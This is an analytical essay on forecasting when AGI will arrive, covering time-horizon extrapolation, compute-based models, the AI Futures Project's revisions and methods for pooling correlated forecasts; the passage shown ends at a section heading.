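Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was not significantly accelerating AI research from end to end. Google had automated some components, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

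Sina Tech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief of the lab that makes Gemini, was attributing Gemini's recovery to AI's help in building its own successors.

The remarks and the report may both be true. AI could help greatly with parts of the work without speeding up the whole, and it could even be necessary to keep progress steady if new ideas are getting harder to find. The two statements also had different audiences. A safety report is a place to reassure people about dangerous abilities, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining a comeback after the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in August that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. I give the October report more weight because it directly addresses the speed of research, but neither statement rules out a recent change.

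Google's finding makes it risky to treat Anthropic's pace as the pace of the whole field, and so does the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models. But Google's finding doesn't refute METR's, since Anthropic may be getting more from AI.

Forecasters have nonetheless changed their forecasts substantially because of METR's estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration at least that large by November at less than 4%. They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Cotra and Mowshowitz also treat the estimate as evidence for early dates. All of them rely heavily on the same METR report, so their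 agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

### Neuroscience

Neuroscience and regulation look like the weakest of Eliot's six streams. Neuroscience could help predict when AI will gain an ability by estimating how much computing the brain does, and so how much a machine might need. Sarma and colleagues report that these estimates vary by orders of magnitude, and that nobody has demonstrated that matching the brain's computing power would produce AGI.

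The effect of an error in estimating the brain's computing power depends on how fast compute grows. With compute growing fivefold a year, an estimate a thousand times too high would delay the predicted date by a little over four years. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the same error would delay it by 20 years. Such an estimate can help set up a forecast, but it is more like a fixed assumption than a source of new evidence, so it gives little reason to change the forecast from month to month.

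A discovery about how brains learn could also give AI developers a new method. This matters more to people who think current systems lack something essential, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that language models have no internal model of the world and can't plan. A forecaster who shares that view would still have to guess which discovery will matter and how long developers will take to use it. Once they use it successfully, the effect will appear in test scores anyway.

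### Regulation

It is clearer how regulation could affect AI progress, because a law could stop or slow the training of new models. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 excludes a deliberate slowdown, so anyone who wants an unconditional forecast must also estimate how likely a slowdown is, and proposed laws are useful evidence for that. Rules that only restrict the sale or use of AI are much less relevant to HLMI, which doesn't depend on adoption.

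New laws are less useful as a sign that AGI is near, because lawmakers mostly react to events that forecasters already know about. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, call for an industry-wide pause largely because of METR's estimate. If a government agreed and passed a law, a forecaster who treated the law as further evidence of rapid progress would be counting METR's estimate twice. Given that estimate, the law might be equally likely whether or not AGI was near, in which case it shouldn't change the forecaster's odds.

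The same law can also be evidence for both an earlier and a later date. A strict limit on training might suggest that officials have seen alarming abilities in private, which would favour an earlier date, but the limit itself would delay AGI. A pool needs separate estimates for what the law suggests about current abilities and how much it would delay AGI, because a general score for "regulatory activity" would hide the difference.

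### When the indicators disagree

Test scores rose quickly in 2026, while the share of companies reporting an effect on profit stayed at 37%. Averaging the two to forecast moderate progress would mix evidence about what AI can do with evidence about whether companies have put it to work and kept the gains. If test scores suggest that AI will be able to do most accounting by 2028, and adoption figures suggest that accounting firms will feel the effect by 2036, the average of 2032 is not a forecast of either event.

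The share of companies reporting an effect on profit could stay at 37% even as the effect grew, for example if the same companies went from a 1% gain in profit to a 5% gain. Competition may also force companies to pass their savings on to customers, so that AI does more of the work without raising profits.

Still, forecasters can't explain away every disappointing figure as a lag. If AI could do most office work cheaply, more companies should eventually notice an effect on profit. One year without an increase in that number is weak evidence that high test scores overstate what AI can do, but five such years would be hard to dismiss. Forecasters should say in advance how long a lag they expect, because otherwise no result could count against their forecasts.

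Some disagreements come from different standards for the same sort of work. In Mertens and colleagues' study, workers accepted over 70% of leading models' answers on 90-minute tasks, but they judged only whether an answer met the minimum a manager would accept. In the test that Hong describes, none of the newer models met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. The tasks also differed. A forecaster has to choose between the two standards before using either result to estimate when AI will be able to do such work.

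## Turning a trend into a date

To turn an indicator into a date, a forecaster must choose a standard, a rule for how the indicator will grow, and how far back to go in the data when estimating the growth rate. The data don't determine any of these choices, and each can move the date by a year or more.

METR's time horizon makes a convenient example because its usual growth rule is simple. If the horizon is *H*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

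*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The time until the horizon reaches a threshold is the number of doublings needed multiplied by *d*. Going from 3 hours to a working month of 167 hours is a 56-fold increase, or about 5.8 doublings. That takes 41 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 23 months if it doubles every four. Todd reports that the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026, so it would reach a working month in September 2029 at the slower rate and in March 2028 at the faster one.

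Mistakes about the starting point shift the forecast date less than their size suggests. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but that range spans only 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months at the faster rate. The effect of a mistake about the doubling time grows with the number of doublings still to come, so it is largest for forecasts of distant thresholds.

### The change of trend around 2024

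*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Extending that trend gave a one-month horizon in about mid-2029. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 moved the date to 2027, or possibly late 2026, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this second result because it rested on seven models.

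A forecaster in early 2025 therefore had to decide which trend to trust. The older one was based on six years of data, while the newer one was based on only seven models, which can easily line up on a steep slope by luck. But OpenAI's o3 lay further above the long-run trend than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.006). Developers had also begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and this was a plausible cause of the speed-up. If a new method was driving progress, earlier data might be of little use for predicting what would come next.

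Todd recalls that he often set his forecasts halfway between the two trends, and that progress then stayed on the faster one. In the example above, the halfway date is December 2028, which neither trend predicts. Someone who couldn't choose between the trends would have done better to give each a probability and accept a forecast with two peaks.

Later data strengthened the evidence for a speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 to 15 points a year on its capability index. Ho and colleagues had found the same near-doubling at the same date. The ratio between the two rates has a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1, and the change could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Only 17 models set a new record in the whole period. A line with one bend fitted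 those records better than a straight line, by enough to move someone who gave the two even odds to about 85% in favour of the bend. However, the comparison didn't test whether progress had been speeding up smoothly all along.

In METR's January 2026 revision of its time horizons, the doubling time depends heavily on the year the trend starts. These doubling times are for the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate.

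| Models included | Doubling time | From 3 to 167 hours | Date, starting in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 37 months | May 2029 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 25 months | May 2028 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 months | September 2027 |

A fast trend can also end. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) accepted the faster rate but predicted a return to a slower one in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. This is plausible, because a developer can multiply a small budget item quickly by moving money from elsewhere, but a large item can't grow much faster than the whole budget. Faisal cites a doubling time of 3.6 months for recent models, which is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown doesn't seem to have arrived by November 2026.

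### Will the doubling time stay the same?

The formula assumes that every doubling takes as long as the last. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this assumption against seven other growth rules, including one in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. It fitted each rule to the early data, checked the predictions against later models, then added the next model and repeated. It judged the rules mainly by their prediction error over the following six months.

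On three of four measures, including the time horizon, the best rule used separate trends for reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several rules with continuous acceleration did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate. The fourth measure, based on programming problems that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

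Rules that fit past data almost equally well can give very different forecasts. If progress followed one trend and then another, it changed speed once and will continue at the new speed until something else changes. If progress is continuously accelerating, it will be faster next year than this year, regardless of what developers invent.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect acceleration eventually. An AI system that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and a horizon with a fixed doubling time never becomes infinite. In the online discussion of METR's announcement by Bloom and colleagues, a co-author explained that the paper made no forecast of this kind because it would have depended too heavily on prior assumptions, such as whether progress speeds up by 10% or 20% with each doubling.

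If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows from 3 hours to 167 hours (one working month) in 18 months, instead of the 23 months it would take at a constant doubling time. It becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling takes 20% less time, the horizon reaches 167 hours in about 14 months and becomes infinite after 20. The larger reduction brings the one-month horizon forward by only a few months, but halves the wait for an infinite one.

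### What counts as arrival

Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing a month as their threshold. First, Richard Ngo argued that AI that could outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month for a task would be better than people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees often start being useful after about a month, so AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job as they do.

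Both reasons are sensible, but neither shows that anything special happens at 167 hours. A threshold ten times higher would take 3.3 more doublings to reach, or 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would add 8 to 10 months at the faster rate, because the 80% horizons in the paper were four to six times shorter.

The tasks Fithian analysed take people up to about 30 hours, so his data don't cover the last two and a half doublings to 167 hours. He sees no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with task length at the same rate. If difficulty levelled off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, the horizon would jump early, while a steeper rise would delay it.

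Even with a well-chosen threshold, extrapolation can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, it assumes the trend will continue. Some forecasters try to do better by modelling what drives the trend.

### From computing power to a date

Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model was an influential early attempt to put a date on transformative AI. It first estimates how much computation training such a system would take, using biological comparisons that range from the computation one brain does over a lifetime to the computation evolution did to produce the brain. It then estimates when somebody will be able to afford that much, given trends in spending, chip prices and the efficiency of training methods.

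In May 2023, Epoch AI released a similar forecasting model, the Direct Approach, which replaces the biological comparisons with scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to past AI models, for how prediction errors shrink as training compute grows. The idea is roughly that an AI model whose errors are small enough could write something as long as a scientific paper that readers couldn't tell from human work. The scaling law gives the training compute needed to reach that point.

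The second half of the calculation hardly changed, and its inputs are open to judgement. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reran the Direct Approach, replacing three of Epoch's inputs with ones from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The rerun kept Epoch's other inputs, including the computing power required.

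| | Epoch's inputs | Experts' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest training run | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Yearly gain in efficiency of methods | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
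| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |

Growth in spending made the most difference, followed by the efficiency of methods. Because their effects multiply, modest differences in yearly growth lead to very different waiting times. With mid-range values and no allowance for cheaper chips, a thousandfold increase in effective computing power takes about 5 years using Epoch's inputs, 12 using the experts' and 17 using the superforecasters'.

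Epoch's inputs mostly extend past trends, and Epoch doesn't present the output as its staff's overall view. The tournament's forecasters had looked at some of the same trends and expected them to slow. Some noted that the cost of the largest training runs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others thought developers would run short of text to train on, or that researchers had done the recent spending to show off.

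The comparison is rough. The tournament closed in October 2022, before some of the research that Epoch used. The tournament's efficiency question was about image classification, which is only a stand-in for the methods behind language models. About a third of the "experts" specialized in neither AI nor existential risk. Still, all three runs used the same model, so the 29-year spread in the medians comes entirely from three inputs that people had to estimate.

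### 53% or 3.75%?

The superforecasters' own estimates were much lower than those the model produced from their inputs. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, compared with the model's 53%. For the experts, the figures were 16% and 65%.

Perhaps the forecasters never worked out what their views implied. They answered questions about spending and efficiency separately from the question about transformative AI, and few people can combine growth rates over decades in their heads. Hadshar's notes give some support for this reading. The survey counted AI as transformative if it led to a year in which world output exceeded every earlier year's by more than 15%. During the tournament, the same superforecasters had given growth that fast a 2.75% chance by 2100, lower than the 3.75% they later gave it by 2070. They may have changed their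 minds in between, but it seems more likely that they hadn't thought the question through very carefully.

Or perhaps they understood the implication but didn't believe the model. The Direct Approach assumes that enough computing power will produce transformative AI. Someone could accept every input and still doubt that, or doubt that such AI would make the economy grow by 15% in a year, given the obstacles of regulation, slow adoption and physical work. If so, the gap reflects how much they distrusted the model. If a superforecaster thinks transformative AI by 2070 is impossible unless the model is right, then a forecast of 3.75% implies about a 7% chance that it is right, because 7% of 53% is roughly 3.75%. For the experts, the same calculation gives 25%.

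Distrust of the model probably explains most of the gap, since carelessness alone is unlikely to produce a 14-fold difference. That distrust was also reasonable, because the model goes from predicting text to transforming the world economy in one step. But 7% is very low for people who had no better model, and carelessness may explain why it was so low. Anyone pooling forecasts has to decide whether to use such forecasters' inputs or their conclusions, because the two imply quite different futures.

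### When AI speeds up AI research

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project model how AI can speed up the research that improves it, which the older approaches mostly leave out. The group is best known for AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Many readers took the title as a prediction, but in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years. A forecaster's median, the date by which they give even odds, can be later than the year they consider most likely. Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still have a median of 2030, because the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

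The AI Futures Project's newer model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), tracks effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods. As effective compute rises, AI does more of the coding at AI companies and gets better at choosing which experiments to run. Methods then improve faster, which raises effective compute faster still. The first big milestone is the Automated Coder, when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would help less before that point.

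Feedback like this makes it hard to name a single date even if the inputs are exactly right. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) works through an example, using illustrative numbers rather than forecasts, in which ability currently doubles every 4.5 months and each doubling comes faster than the last. If progress is perfectly smooth, growth becomes infinite after 16.65 months. If progress depends on a few large ideas that arrive at random, the possible dates are widely spread with a long tail, and there is a 14–20% chance of reaching that point within a year.

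#### Three revisions in a year

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved its forecasts for the Automated Coder earlier. The median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasts changed partly because of new time horizons from METR, but both men also changed inputs that the data don't determine. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

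With those two changes, a plain exponential that starts at three hours reaches the threshold in 38 months instead of 60, counting a working year as 2,000 hours. The full model is more complicated, so his median didn't move by the full 22 months.

By August, the group was openly unhappy with basing its forecast on the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would do. The group therefore added two other indicators, company revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In a simple version of the uplift method, the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's central values were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target uplift of 20. Going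 from an extra speed of 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The method looks more concrete than guessing at time horizons, but each of its inputs is disputed too. The table changes one input at a time, using other figures mentioned in the update.

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Target uplift | Time to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
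| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months (adjusted staff survey) | 20 | 15 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 (full model's median) | 25 months |

Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him basically the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. It is a weak case of convergence of evidence, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods, which feed into the same larger model. The forecasters admit in the update that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

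The forecasters use judgement again after the model has run. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. The group also clarified in August that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

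#### The November update

METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic then led to a much bigger change. Lifland and colleagues switched their focus to a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

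They reached the new date partly by running the old model many times with different inputs and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, as they took METR's report to imply. The median date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the date became later, because most of the runs they had kept showed faster growth than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

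Several simpler extrapolations gave somewhat later dates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's self-reported productivity gave mid-2028.

Filtering is a legitimate way to update a forecast, but it works best when a fair number of runs match the evidence. Here very few did, so the February date comes from unusual combinations of inputs. Filtering also assumes that the model's structure is right and only its inputs were wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods avoid some of these problems, but several also depend on data from Anthropic, so their dates could all be too early if the company's recent progress was a temporary surge.

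## Pooling different sources into one probability

A forecaster who wants to turn a survey result, some extrapolated trends and a model's output into one probability needs a rule for combining them and a judgement about how much the sources overlap. People argue mostly about the rule, but the judgement can change the answer more.

### Three rules and one example

Suppose three sources use the same definition of AGI and put the chance of reaching it by a certain year at 10%, 30% and 60%. The simple average is 33%.

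Another rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 1/9, 3/7 and 3/2. Their product is 1/14, and its cube root is about 0.415, which corresponds to a probability of 29%. This is lower than the plain average because odds of 1 to 9 are much further from even than odds of 3 to 2, so the 10% lowers the result more than the 60% raises it.

A third rule, extremising, pushes the result away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 1.5, odds of 0.415 become 0.267, or 21%.

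| Rule | Pooled odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | | 33% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.415 | 29% |
| Extremised, exponent 1.5 | 0.267 | 21% |
| Extremised, exponent 3 | 0.071 | 7% |

Raising the geometric mean of the three odds to the power of 3 undoes the cube root and leaves their product. This product is the correct pooled odds if each source started from even odds and then found evidence that neither of the others had. The exponent can therefore be read as the number of separate sources the forecaster thinks there are, from 1 if the three count as a single source to 3 if each counts in full.

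The 50% in this recipe is not always a good choice. *Skew-Adjusted Extremization* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2022) defines extremising as moving a pooled forecast away from a reference value, which need not be 50%. If every source would have said 10% before looking at any evidence, the pooled 29% is a sign that the evidence favours AGI, and extremising should raise it, to 44% with the same exponent of 1.5. So the same three numbers give 21% or 44%, depending on what the sources believed before they saw the evidence. There is no agreed starting point for AGI by a given year, which is a good reason to be wary of extremising at all.

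### When each rule is right

The plain average suits rival models when exactly one of them is right and nobody knows which. The chance of AGI is then each model's chance of being right times the chance of AGI if it is right, summed over all the models. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay defending the plain average, describes a similar case in which one of several experts is well calibrated and knows everything the others know, but the listener can't tell which one.

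In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that the geometric mean suits people who have the same information but interpret it differently. Their main argument is that it gives the same result whether people update on new information before or after their opinions are pooled. Suppose two experts say 10% and 60%, and then a result comes out that is four times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. If the experts update first, their probabilities become 31% and 86%, which average to 58%. If a forecaster first averages the original probabilities to 35% and then updates, the answer is 68%. The plain average depends on the order, which makes little sense and lets whoever controls the timing of the news influence the result. The geometric mean of the odds gives 62% either way.

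Neither kind of average works well when people each have different private information. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who all start with a low probability for some event, and each of whom has private evidence that raises it to 90%. The panel has more evidence than any one member, so its probability should be above 90%, but any average would leave it at 90%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the experts' probabilities for each outcome in this case, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

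Members of real groups mostly share some of their information but not all of it. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies experts who are dependent for this reason, and some of its results are surprising. Suppose two people each draw ten balls from an urn and get four black ones, so both estimate that 40% of the balls are black. They then learn that six of the balls they drew were the same. If those six included all four black balls, the two people have seen 14 different balls, of which four were black, or 29%. If the six included no black balls, eight of the 14 were black, or 57%. The two 40% estimates are not enough to determine the combined estimate, because it depends on how many of the shared balls were black.

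If exactly one of several events must happen, the plain averages of experts' probabilities for them add up to 100%, but the probabilities from the geometric mean of the odds may not. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three such events and three experts, who each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Pooling the odds separately gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%. Dietrich and List's version of the geometric rule rescales the results so that they add up to 100%, but the pooled chance of "AGI before 2035" can then change when someone splits "later" into two periods.

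Extreme forecasts also affect the two averages very differently. In the discussion below the essay, a commenter imagines nine people who put someone's chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth who says one in ten. The plain average is about 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain. Another commenter replies with an example about the chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence. Nine people estimate it from the sequence's length alone, while the tenth has looked the sequence up and found that it belongs to the virus that causes COVID-19. The numbers could be identical in both examples, even though the tenth person is badly wrong about the lottery and is the only one informed about the virus.

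The geometric mean of the odds did slightly better than the plain average of forecasts on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with a Brier score of 0.130 against 0.138 (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores to 0.116 and 0.122, about twice the gain from switching from the plain average to the geometric mean. Extremising with an exponent of 1.55 improved the 0.116 to 0.111, but that was the exponent that worked best in hindsight. Extremising mainly corrects for forecasts that are too timid, so it helps less when forecasters don't have that bias.

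### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Better sources should presumably get more weight. Economists and statisticians have studied how much more since 1969, when Bates and Granger published a method for combining two forecasts of a quantity such as next month's sales. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the half-century of research that followed.

Bates and Granger chose the weights that make the combined forecast's errors vary as little as possible. If two unbiased forecasts have error variances *a* and *b*, and *c* is the covariance between their errors, the weight on the first is

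*w* = (*b* − *c*) / (*a* + *b* − 2*c*)

and the other forecast gets 1 − *w*. Suppose one forecast typically misses by 1 and the other by 2, so the variances are 1 and 4. If their errors are unrelated, the better forecast gets 80% of the weight, and the combination's variance is 0.8. Equal weights would give 1.25, which is worse than using the better forecast alone.

In theory, the best weights never do worse than the best single forecast. But the forecaster has to estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from past errors, and the weights are sensitive to those estimates. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5 instead of zero, the weaker forecast's weight falls from 20% to zero. If the correlation is 0.8, the weight is −33%, so the forecaster should move away from the weaker forecast. A few dozen past errors aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

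Weighting sources unequally also helps little when they are about equally good. If two sources typically miss by 1 and 1.2 and their errors are unrelated, the best weights give a variance of 0.59 and equal weights give 0.61. A small mistake in estimating the weights would erase that difference.

These two facts explain most of the forecast combination puzzle, the repeated finding that a simple average beats more sophisticated methods. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount to produce meaningfully different results, because errors in the underlying forecasts are much larger than the effect of the weights. A study quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) found "only a very modest case" for anything but equal weights. The same seems to be true of probabilities. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast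 Aggregation* notes that the plain average often outperforms more sophisticated rules, which tend to fit the quirks of past data.

Unequal weights can give more accurate forecasts than equal weights when there is enough data to learn them. In the M4 competition of 100,000 time series, the second most accurate method learned its weights from all of them. A simple equal-weight combination still came third on the yearly series. AGI forecasts have no past errors from which to learn weights, so anyone who sets unequal weights is relying on judgement.

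Equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on which sources someone chose to list. Weighting Eliot's six streams equally, for example, would give neuroscience and regulation a third of the total between them. Wang and colleagues report that including inaccurate forecasts makes an average worse, and that researchers often do better by averaging only some of the forecasts they have. One procedure they describe drops any method that does worse than a crude benchmark, then drops one of any pair whose errors are highly correlated. Someone pooling AI forecasts could do the first step by judgement, but the second requires data on forecast errors, which don't exist yet for AGI.

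### Epoch AI's pool of timelines

The most careful attempt to pool forecasts of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive is probably the 2023 review by Wynroe and colleagues at Epoch AI. It divided ten forecasts into model-based and judgement-based ones. The model-based forecasts were the outputs of explicit calculations, while the judgement-based ones were the overall opinions of individuals or groups, who might have consulted any number of models.

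Eight staff members set the weights. For each model, they estimated how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. For each judgement-based forecast, they estimated how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question. Epoch AI scaled each person's numbers to add up to 1 and averaged them.

| Forecast | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% |
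| Semi-informative priors (years of trying without success) | 0.28 | 6% | 11% |
| Phase transitions (past jumps in economic growth) | 0.16 | 3% | 8% |
| Insights still needed | 0.03 | 4% | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 1% | 25% |
| Pool of the five models | | 8% | 27% |
| Samotsvety (a team of very accurate forecasters) | 0.40 | 28% | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 29% | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 15% | 60% |
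| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 12% | 40% |
| Pool of the five judgements | | 25% | 57% |

The pooled models reached 50% in 2089 and the pooled judgements in 2045. Epoch AI did not merge the two.

It combined the models using a plain weighted average, because each model starts from different assumptions and its weight represents the chance that those assumptions are right. It combined the forecasters' judgements using the geometric mean of the odds, because each forecaster had already tried to take everything into account.

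The reasoning about judgements is sound, but a plain average doesn't suit the models very well. It is meant for rival models of which one is right, and these five are not really rivals. The semi-informative priors model deliberately leaves out most of what people know about AI to find a sensible starting point. Somebody could accept it completely and still think, after looking at the evidence, that biological anchors gives the better date. The brain emulation model estimates when people could simulate a human brain rather than forecasting AGI directly, so it gives at best a latest date for AGI in case other routes fail.

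The pooled result for the models also depends heavily on who sets the weights. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. With the table's figures, their weights give chances of about 41% and 16% by 2050. The judgement-based forecasts were much closer together, so changing their weights has less effect. The models' pooled chance for 2030 is 8%, as high as the highest of the five figures, although averaging those figures gives 6%. The difference is presumably because Epoch AI fitted gamma curves to the forecasts and averaged the curves.

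Several of the ten sources depend on each other. Cotra built the biological anchors model and her personal forecast updates it, so her work appears in both groups. Karnofsky drew on several of the models. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus. Staff who gave the biological anchors model a high weight also tended to weight Cotra's own forecast highly. Merging the two groups would therefore have counted some of the same thinking twice.

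The expert survey got the lowest weight of the five judgements. Its respondents gave a 40% chance by 2050, against the pool's 57%. A year later, the 2023 survey put the 50% date for HLMI at 2047, which closed most of the gap. Someone who trusted the pool in early 2023 would have anticipated the direction in which expert opinion shifted. This is modest evidence in the pool's favour, but it doesn't show whether either forecast is right.

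The review is now out of date. Most of its inputs predate ChatGPT, and all of them predate reasoning models. For model-based forecasts, people now look more to models of AI speeding up its own development, such as the one the AI Futures Project revises every few months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a later review, compares judgement-based forecasts from company leaders, AI researchers, Metaculus, a group of superforecasters and Samotsvety. These groups gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by years ranging from 2026 to 2047, but they defined it differently and made their forecasts at different times between 2022 and 2025. This later review gives every group some weight, without using a formula, and concludes that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, though many expect it to take much longer.

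Without the formula, the conclusion is only "a realistic possibility", which nobody can score. That may not be much of a loss, because the formula's answer changed so much with one person's weights.

### How many sources are there really?

Averaging works because errors cancel, and they cancel only if they differ. Suppose *n* sources each estimate a date with the same error variance, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then the variance of one source multiplied by

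*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

If *n* sources have errors of equal variance and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times that of a single source. Adding sources shrinks the second term but doesn't change *r*. With six sources and a correlation of 0.6, the result is 0.6 + 0.4/6, or about 0.67. The six sources therefore reduce the variance only as much as 1.5 independent sources would (1 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.5).

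| Correlation of errors | 3 sources | 6 sources | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between sources is *r*, pooling them can never provide more information than 1/*r* independent sources would, however many there are. At a correlation of only 0.3, the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey would provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones.

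Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked this out for a more general case. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, call their result surprising and describe what an extra correlated expert adds as "usually very little". A forecaster with five similar sources should therefore look for a different kind of source, even a fairly poor one, instead of a sixth similar one.

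The effective number is also the right extremising exponent, at least when the sources start from even odds and their evidence has normally distributed errors with equal variance and equal correlation. The correct pooled odds are then the geometric mean of the sources' odds, raised to the power of the effective number. Anyone who chooses an exponent is therefore assuming a correlation, even if they haven't thought about it. For the three sources at 10%, 30% and 60%, an exponent of 1.5 assumes a correlation of 0.5.

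#### Agreement can hide the problem

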